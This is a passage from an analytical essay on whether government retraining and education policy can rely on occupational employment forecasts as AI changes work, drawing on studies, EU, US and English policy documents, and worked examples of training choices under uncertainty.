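These results are discouraging for schemes like the UK's National Retraining Scheme, which the government announced in 2017 to help adults whose jobs might change or disappear because of automation. Employers' organisations and trade unions helped to design it. Its first service, a website called Get Help to Retrain, opened in the Liverpool area in 2019. It asked people about their skills, suggested other occupations and directed them to courses and vacancies.

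The government closed the scheme in October 2020 and moved its work into the National Skills Fund, which also paid for Skills Bootcamps. The scheme had hardly gone beyond advice and had not reached the whole country, so its closure is weak evidence about whether retraining can help workers displaced by automation. It does show how hard it is to organise a programme around a threat that has not yet put most people out of work. People who still have jobs have little reason to give up evenings or wages to prepare for losing them when the loss is only forecast.

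### Trainees from AI-exposed occupations

*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) matched each person who took federally funded training between 2012 and 2023 with a similar jobseeker who had received only help with job search. Both had left jobs in the same broad group of occupations, with similar AI exposure, and finished their programmes in the same year.

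Trainees who had left highly exposed occupations earned about $1,470 a quarter more than matched comparison workers. This gain was about 25 percent smaller than the gain for trainees from less exposed occupations. People who trained for a highly exposed occupation gained $1,039 a quarter, 29 percent less than the $1,470.

Hyman and colleagues describe this as a penalty compared with people who chose more general training. But the $1,470 is an average for everyone who had left an exposed occupation, including those who trained for another exposed occupation. If half of the whole group did so and gained $1,039, the other half must have gained about $1,900, and the penalty would be 45 percent.

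The finding is also better evidence of the danger of training for another exposed job than of the returns to courses in using or building AI. The study classes an occupation as "AI-intensive" if it scored above the median on a 2017 measure of how suitable its tasks were for machine learning. Customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks were among the most common highly exposed jobs that trainees had left, while Harvard University (2025) lists movers and industrial truck drivers among the least exposed. Training as an office clerk would therefore count as choosing AI-intensive work, and learning to drive a forklift would count as avoiding it.

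The size of the gains is uncertain. The estimated gains are much larger than the randomised trial of federal training suggests, and the matched jobseekers may have differed from the trainees in ways the records do not show. Hyman and colleagues had usable data for only about 6 percent of training periods. Their main sample excludes anyone without earnings in any of the three quarters before or after the programme, but including them hardly changed the results.

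The state of the labour market may matter more than the retraining course. In a later version of the paper, Hyman and colleagues report that the gain for people from exposed occupations rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–24. They attribute the increase mainly to moves into less exposed work. But in the earlier version, they found that gains were largest when employers were short of workers, and such gains could shrink if AI displaced many people at once.

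Hyman and colleagues also estimate that 25 to 40 percent of occupations are "AI retrainable", meaning that people who leave them tend to move to jobs that are better paid and more exposed to AI. Such moves are encouraging if AI makes these workers more productive, but could lead to another layoff if AI replaces them. Nine months of earnings data is too little to show which will happen.

### Wrong occupation, poor teaching or no employer

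A retraining programme can prepare people for the wrong occupation, teach them badly, or teach them well for employers who will not hire them. Earnings may not rise in any of these cases. To tell the failures apart, researchers need to know what people learned, where they then worked and what those jobs paid.

The problem at St. Nick's in the WorkAdvance trial was probably the choice of occupation. Employers in the target sector hired its trainees, but the jobs paid too little to make a difference. The three disappointing health trials are harder to interpret. Their participants received little extra training, so the trials could not properly test either the teaching or the choice of occupation.

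In the TAA study, 51 percent of participants had earned a qualification by the end, against 21 percent of the comparison group, so failure to complete courses was at most part of the problem. Yet only 37 percent of those who trained for an occupation were working in it. The others may have found that employers wanted experience, looked for work during the recession, or taken a better job.

More than half of those who trained for production jobs found work in that field, although manufacturing employment was shrinking. Only about a third of those who trained for healthcare support, which was growing, found work in it. This suggests that growth in an occupation was not the deciding factor in whether trainees found work there. The participants came from manufacturing, so manufacturers may have valued their experience more than the course.

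Poor teaching is the hardest failure to detect because these studies count certificates rather than test skills. Employers who reject a course's graduates may be prejudiced against short courses, or may have noticed that the graduates learned little.

The studies also do not show how often a bad forecast was to blame. To find out, researchers would have to compare people who trained for occupations that grew as projected with similar people whose chosen occupations did not. The federal records that Hyman and colleagues used already include the target occupation of many trainees, which researchers could compare with the state's projections from the year each person enrolled. They would need to follow earnings for longer than three quarters, since an occupation that is hiring today can still be the wrong choice five years later.

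## What education policy made for AI can and cannot take from forecasts

Since March 2025, the European Union, the United States and England have published training plans that respond to AI. The plans are based on different forecasts, which disagree widely about computing jobs.

### Current policies and the forecasts behind them

In August 2025, the US Departments of Labor, Commerce and Education proposed that employers should decide what publicly funded training covers. Their report, *America's Talent Strategy*, criticises a "train and pray" model, in which people take a course and hope it leads to a job. The departments want to favour courses for well-paid occupations that companies find hard to fill, ideally with a guaranteed job or interview at the end. They also want "stackable" training, meaning short courses that add up to a larger qualification.

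For AI itself, the first priority is basic AI literacy, according to Taylor Stockton, the Labor Department's chief innovation officer, in Nextgov's *Education and workforce training form core of national AI strategy* (2025). The US Department of Labor (2026) has since published a framework for teaching it.

This approach depends more on what employers need now than on ten-year projections. BLS projections still matter because states use them to decide which courses qualify for federal training money. The US Department of Labor's AI Workforce Hub is meant to add public and private data on how AI is changing the demand for jobs and skills. In April 2026, officials still expected to launch it in "the coming months", according to FedScoop (2026).

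The European Commission's *The Union of Skills* (2025) proposed that by 2030 at least 32 percent of students in higher education, and 45 percent of those in initial vocational training, should study science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). In 2022 the shares were 27.1 and 36.2 percent. Reaching the vocational target would mean moving another 900,000 pupils into STEM, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Recommendation of 9 March 2026 on human capital* (2026). The Council also wants more university capacity in computing and AI.

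Cedefop (2026) offers its latest forecast as a basis for these policies. It expects the number of ICT professionals and technicians to grow by 2.5 percent a year until 2035. The largest number in the debate, however, is a shortfall against a policy target, not a forecast of demand. The European Commission's *Recommendation for a Council Recommendation on human capital in the European Union* (2026) says that in 2025 the EU was 9.5 million ICT specialists short of its target of 20 million by 2030. The EU therefore had about 10.5 million, which at Cedefop's growth rate would become 11.9 million in 2030, some 8 million below the target. The two sets of job categories may not match exactly, and a target can be an ambition, but a minister would be badly mistaken to read the 9.5 million as unfilled jobs.

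Another European figure has changed meaning, as the American "shortfall" of scientists did in the 1980s. In March 2026 the Council wrote that the EU would need 6.2 to 7 million "AI-related workers" by 2027. In November the Commission gave the same range for workers with "advanced AI skills".

Other European measures depend less on forecasts. The Commission's November package includes a plan to improve basic skills and a pilot AI Literacy Certificate from the 2027/28 school year, according to Xinhua's *EU unveils education package to tackle declining skills, teacher shortages* (2026). Policymakers don't need a forecast to see a problem with basic skills, because a third of the EU's 15-year-olds underachieve in mathematics.

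Skills England (2026), a government agency, combines other departments' job projections with its own analysis to work out which courses ten priority sectors need. Its *Assessment of priority skills to 2030* projected that employment in priority occupations would grow by 15 percent in five years. Its *Sector Skills Needs Assessment* (2026) projects 239,000 more digital and technology jobs between 2025 and 2035, with programmers gaining the most. This projection assumes that every priority occupation will grow as fast as the digital sector did from 2011 to 2024. Skills England considered the evidence on AI too weak to justify an adjustment, but it warns of a "heightened risk" that the figures are too high.

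Colleges also cannot learn from these figures that demand for an occupation is expected to fall. Skills England's *Skills Needs Assessments technical annex* (2026) states that when a department projects that a priority occupation will shrink, the agency records the change as zero. The annex also warns against using the digital projections for "detailed policy making decisions", which presumably include how many places to fund on a programming course.

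Official forecasts for computing now range very widely:

| Forecast | Workers covered | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| BLS | Computer and mathematical occupations, US | 7.3% |
| Skills England, alternative scenario | Priority digital and technology occupations | 11% |
| Skills England, central scenario | The same occupations | 27% |
| Cedefop | ICT professionals and technicians, EU | 28% |
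| UK Treasury, used by Skills England | Technology jobs in financial services | 86% |

Some of this variation reflects real differences between countries and occupations, but much of it probably comes from the forecasting methods. The Treasury, for example, assumed that the rapid growth of 2021 to 2024, 6.4 percent a year, would continue.

The Council concedes that forecasts for an occupation "tend to differ substantially", partly because they assume different amounts of automation, and recommends comparing and combining them. This helps if the forecasts' errors are independent, but not much if most of the forecasts extend trends from before generative AI.

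### The argument for caution

The case against relying on these figures has four premises:

1. Official forecasts usually get the direction of change right for broad groups of occupations.
2. They are much worse at predicting the size of changes and the declines that technology causes.
3. Courses commit people for years.
4. AI may change work faster than the technologies in the models' historical data did.

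If these are all true, governments can use forecasts to decide roughly which fields to favour, but not to set the number of places on particular courses.

Most occupational groups grow in most decades, so correctly forecasting the direction of change is weak evidence of skill. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has been little better than chance at picking the occupations that will grow faster than average. It does reliably identify shifts that have been under way for decades, such as the decline of office and production work, so education policy should rely on forecasts of direction only for those shifts.

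The evidence about size and technological decline is much stronger, as the cases of typists and telemarketers show. But BLS correctly forecast some declines and wrongly forecast others, so planners who know that forecasts tend to understate change still don't know which occupations' forecasts to lower.

Some courses commit students to an occupation more than others. A nursing degree leads mainly to nursing, while computer science graduates often work in other fields. Colleges are often more committed than their students, because they have to hire lecturers and equip laboratories. Enrolment targets set for future years add to the delay before students graduate. A student who starts a four-year degree in autumn 2030, and so counts towards the EU's enrolment target for that year, will graduate in 2034.

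The least certain part of the argument is whether AI will affect jobs differently from earlier technologies. BLS warns that its methods may fail if technology changes much faster than before. Handel found no general acceleration in job losses up to 2019, but the fall in young people's employment in exposed occupations came later. *Even Economists Aren't Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (Chicago Booth Review, 2026) reports a May 2026 poll of a panel of US economists. With responses weighted by confidence, almost two-thirds were uncertain whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries within ten years. More than half expected it to reduce the earnings potential of substantial numbers of high-skilled workers.

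The panel agreed most that AI would make the returns to education substantially more uncertain, a view held by nearly 70 percent. Greater uncertainty is a reason to prefer education that keeps options open, but it does not mean that education will pay less on average.

The argument therefore holds if its claim about direction is narrowed. The premise about speed holds as long as faster change is a real possibility, and the evidence supports that possibility.

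### Planning without official forecasts

One objection to dropping official forecasts is that governments would turn to worse ones, of which there are many. The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2027* (2026) forecasts 89 million more jobs by 2032, based on a survey of more than 1,500 employers. Together they employ over 24 million people, well under 1 percent of the world's workers, and account for about a fifth of global stock market value. Small firms and the public sector may have quite different plans. Code.org's million unfilled jobs and the bootcamps' placement rates show that forecasts can be unreliable when the people making them benefit from them.

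Private forecasts are not always worse than official ones. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that about 11 million American workers in declining occupations may need new jobs, with a range of 6 to 16 million depending on how fast employers automate. BLS gives no such range, but it has a long public record of errors, which readers can use to judge how far to trust its forecasts.

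So the reply is a good reason to keep producing official forecasts, but a weaker reason to let them decide how many people study each subject. Keeping the present mix of college courses amounts to assuming that every occupation will keep its share of jobs. BLS has beaten that benchmark only narrowly, so ignoring its detailed projections would usually have done little harm, except in long declines such as typing, where the benchmark does badly.

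### A choice between specific and general training

Suppose a student can train for one occupation or take a more general course. The specific training adds $12,000 a year to earnings if the occupation grows and $2,000 if it shrinks. The general course adds $7,000 either way. If *p* is the chance that the occupation grows:

expected gain from specific training = 12,000*p* + 2,000(1 − *p*) = 2,000 + 10,000*p*

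This equals $7,000 when *p* is 50 percent, so the student should choose the specific training if growth is more likely than not.

The BLS projections for 1984–95 give realistic values for *p*. Of the 295 occupations that BLS expected to grow, 215 did, or 73 percent. Of the 53 that it expected to shrink, 16 grew, or 30 percent. At these rates, specific training is worth $9,300 on average after a projection of growth and $5,000 after a projection of decline, so the student should follow the forecast in both cases.

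But the forecast adds less than those figures suggest. Two-thirds of the occupations grew, so a student who ignored the forecast and always chose specific training would have gained about $8,600 a year on average. Following the forecast would have raised that to $8,900. The extra $300 comes entirely from avoiding the 53 occupations that BLS expected to shrink.

Now suppose AI makes more occupations shrink, while BLS remains as good at telling them apart as it was then. It still projects a decline for 32 percent of those that shrink and, wrongly, for 7 percent of those that grow:

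| Occupations that shrink | Chance of growth if BLS projects growth | Gain from specific training if BLS projects growth | Chance of growth if BLS projects decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34%, as in 1984–95 | 73% | $9,300 | 30% |
| 50% | 58% | $7,800 | 18% |
| 60% | 48% | $6,800 | 13% |

As change speeds up, projections of growth become less reliable and projections of decline more so. Specific training stops being the better choice once about 58 percent of occupations shrink. Such widespread decline would be extraordinary across the whole economy in a single decade, but it could happen among the occupations most exposed to AI.

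Course length matters too. Suppose the occupation is growing when the student enrols, and each year there is a 10 or 20 percent chance that it starts a lasting decline. If earnings depend on its state at graduation, the expected gain from specific training is:

| Length of course | 10% risk a year | 20% risk a year |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | $11,500 | $10,900 |
| Two years | $10,100 | $8,400 |
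| Four years | $8,600 | $6,100 |

At the higher risk, the four-year course is worse than general training, even though the occupation was growing when the student enrolled. If the specific course also takes a year longer than the general one, and that year costs $30,000 in lost earnings, the student loses the equivalent of $3,000 a year over ten years of work. The chance of growth then has to be at least 80 percent to justify the specific course, which is higher than the record of BLS growth projections supports.

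The example exaggerates the importance of direction. Newcomers may still find good jobs in an occupation that shrinks by 3 percent, but usually not in one that shrinks by half. The example also describes only one student. If thousands act on the same forecast, the $12,000 will fall, as the cobweb model predicts.

### Ranges and scenarios

Publishing a range would at least show the uncertainty. BLS projects that the number of customer service representatives will fall by 5.3 percent by 2035. In the 1984–95 round, its average error for occupations with at least 500,000 workers was about 12 percent. An error of that size in either direction would give a range from a decline of about 17 percent to growth of about 6 percent. Even this range would be too narrow in many cases, because errors often exceed the average.

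BLS used to publish low, moderate and high alternatives for its projections, but it dropped the alternatives in the 1990s. They differed mainly in the assumed growth of the whole economy. Restoring them in that form would do little to help predict whether software will replace a particular group of clerks.

England's scenarios for four sectors have a similar weakness, because none gives a college a clear picture of what a bad outcome would look like. The alternative scenario for digital jobs cuts their growth from 27 to 11 percent, but it does so by using an older set of economy-wide projections, not by assuming that AI will do more of the work. For manufacturing, the central figure uses a scenario called "technological opportunities" and the alternative uses the "baseline", while for professional services the two are swapped. A scenario for the creative industries includes AI's effect on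 productivity, but it also assumes much more investment, so employment grows faster than in the central case.

A useful set of scenarios would vary how quickly employers adopt AI and how much demand rises when output gets cheaper, and would allow for falling employment. It is still unclear whether students would make better choices if they were shown a range of outlooks. De Koning and colleagues' experiment with Dutch pupils tested single outlooks, and even those had small effects.

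### Faster data and shorter courses

Official short-term projections in the United States often take one to two years to produce, so some describe the recent past by the time they appear. Renski (2023), in *New Data Sources and Opportunities for Forecasting Labor Demand and Skills Mix*, considers online job advertisements as an alternative. The advertisements are available almost immediately and can be broken down by region.

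Job advertisements have serious biases. Low-paid jobs may be underrepresented, because employers usually have to pay to advertise. Some firms also advertise continuously to collect CVs, even when they have no vacancy. Renski knew of no large study that had compared forecasts based on advertisements with official forecasts and actual outcomes. He recommends publishing forecasts as ranges and warns against using recent trends to forecast ten or twenty years ahead.

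Payroll data have problems too, as the gap between ADP's records and the government survey showed, so fast data are most useful when several sources agree.

Data on current vacancies can also make overshooting worse. In the cobweb model, gluts form when students choose long courses, such as four-year degrees, because there are many vacancies at the time. The same data are much more useful for choosing a three-month course, which may end before the market changes.

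This is the main argument for short and stackable courses, which both the American departments and the European Commission support. But among the health programmes, the short courses had no detectable effect on earnings, unlike Project QUEST's longer ones. If a shorter course in the example paid $9,000 instead of $12,000 when the occupation grew, the chance of growth would have to be 71 percent to justify it. A shorter course reduces the risk that the job market will change before students graduate, but it may leave out what made the longer one valuable.

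Stacking qualifications could let students stop or change direction without losing everything, but only if employers value each part by itself. A government cannot ensure that by putting the parts in a common framework.

### General against vocational education

A more general education is another way to rely less on forecasts. *General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Lifecycle* (Hanushek, Schwerdt, Woessmann and colleagues, 2017) tested whether vocational education helps people early in their careers but makes them less adaptable later. It used survey data from 11 countries to compare employment at different ages between people with general and vocational education. Those with vocational education were more likely to have a job when young, but the advantage shrank with age and eventually reversed. The pattern was strongest in countries with large apprenticeship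 systems.

Figures from the Council of the European Union fit the first half of this pattern. In 2024, 84.3 percent of recent vocational graduates who had learned partly at work were employed, compared with 69.7 percent of those who had not. These figures cover only recent graduates and do not measure their employment at 55.

There are two reasons not to conclude that everyone should choose general education. First, Hanushek and colleagues compared people of different ages at one time, so they had to assume that the kinds of people who chose each path did not change much between generations. Second, early earnings are worth more than late ones. At a discount rate of 3 percent, an extra $3,000 a year for the first 15 years of a 40-year career is worth about twice as much as the same amount lost in the last 15.

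AI gives another reason for doubt, because the surveys date from the 1990s and the older workers in them had lived through changes that hit manual and routine work hardest. AI is good at writing, summarising and analysis, which general education teaches, so an electrician's specific skills may hold their value better than a graduate's general ones. The European Commission reports that most occupations with widespread shortages require medium-level vocational qualifications, although those shortages may not exist in twenty years.

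Reading, mathematics and the ability to learn a new job are probably the safest general investments, because people need them on both paths. The value of teaching AI literacy is harder to judge. Lessons on how to check a model's answers may stay useful, but practice with a particular tool could be out of date before a pupil leaves school. The American framework and the European certificate are too new for anyone to know whether such teaching raises earnings.

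### Employer promises and insurance

A job guarantee moves some of the risk from the student to the employer, who knows more about the firm's hiring plans. The success of sectoral programmes such as Per Scholas supports involving employers, though the programmes' screening and training probably mattered too. A guaranteed interview protects students much less than a guaranteed job, and even a guaranteed job covers only the start of a career. Employers also tend to offer fewer guarantees in a slump, when students need them most.

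Insurance pays out after the loss, so nobody has to forecast which occupation will shrink. It could be income support, paid retraining or a temporary top-up for people who accept a lower-paid job. In the training example, a scheme that raised the bad outcome from $2,000 to $5,000 would lower the chance of growth needed for specific training to break even from 50 to 29 percent. Students could then sensibly choose specific training for occupations with much less certain prospects. The public would bear part of the cost, and some students might take more risks than they should.

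Studies of the American Trade Adjustment Assistance programme disagree about its effect on earnings. The programme required officials to decide whether trade had caused each layoff. Deciding whether AI had caused one would be at least as hard, so a scheme that covers displaced workers regardless of the cause would be simpler to run.

The EU is funding a €14.5 million Skills Guarantee pilot for car industry workers at risk of unemployment, according to The Brussels Times' *EU skills initiative targets car industry jobs in green transition push* (2026). That is about €60 for each of the roughly 240,000 jobs that EU car manufacturing lost between 2019 and 2024.

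### Scoring forecasts routinely

Checking past forecasts against actual employment is probably the cheapest remedy. BLS already publishes such evaluations, and Skills England and Cedefop could do the same for every edition, comparing their forecasts with ones that hold each occupation's share of employment constant or extend a simple trend. They could report results for occupations with high AI exposure separately, since an average over hundreds of occupations can hide large errors in the few that technology is changing.

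Scoring a projection only after ten years would be useless to most current students. Agencies could instead check each projection every year and publish a warning when an occupation leaves its expected path. The fall in American customer service employment would have triggered a warning years before the 2019–29 projection ended. A college could then look for the cause before admitting another class. Some warnings would be false, because surveys are noisy and job categories change, so a warning should lead to a review rather than an automatic cut.

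### Steering by AI exposure

Governments could also skip employment forecasts and direct students away from occupations with high AI exposure. Exposure scores already exist for almost every occupation, while a decline may take years to appear in employment data. In the 2010s, Frey and Osborne's automation scores added information to the BLS projections.

An occupation's exposure to AI does not show whether demand for its workers will rise or fall, so the same fact can support opposite policies. The EU wants many more people to study computing because AI is spreading, while American students are leaving computing, apparently for the same reason.

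Physical jobs that seem protected from AI are not safe either, because many are shrinking for other reasons. If a government publicised a list of "AI-proof" jobs, it could also draw too many workers into them, which would lower pay even if AI never affected the work.

Hyman and colleagues' study of retraining gives some support for shifting training away from occupations exposed to AI, because people who trained for them gained less. But they still gained, so closing those courses would have deprived them of something valuable.

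Exposure is more useful for deciding which courses to watch and how to design them. A college that trains paralegals could keep the course, teach the specialised material in the final year and track how many graduates find legal work. If hiring fell for two years in a row, the college could admit fewer students. Those already enrolled would have spent most of their time on skills other employers want.
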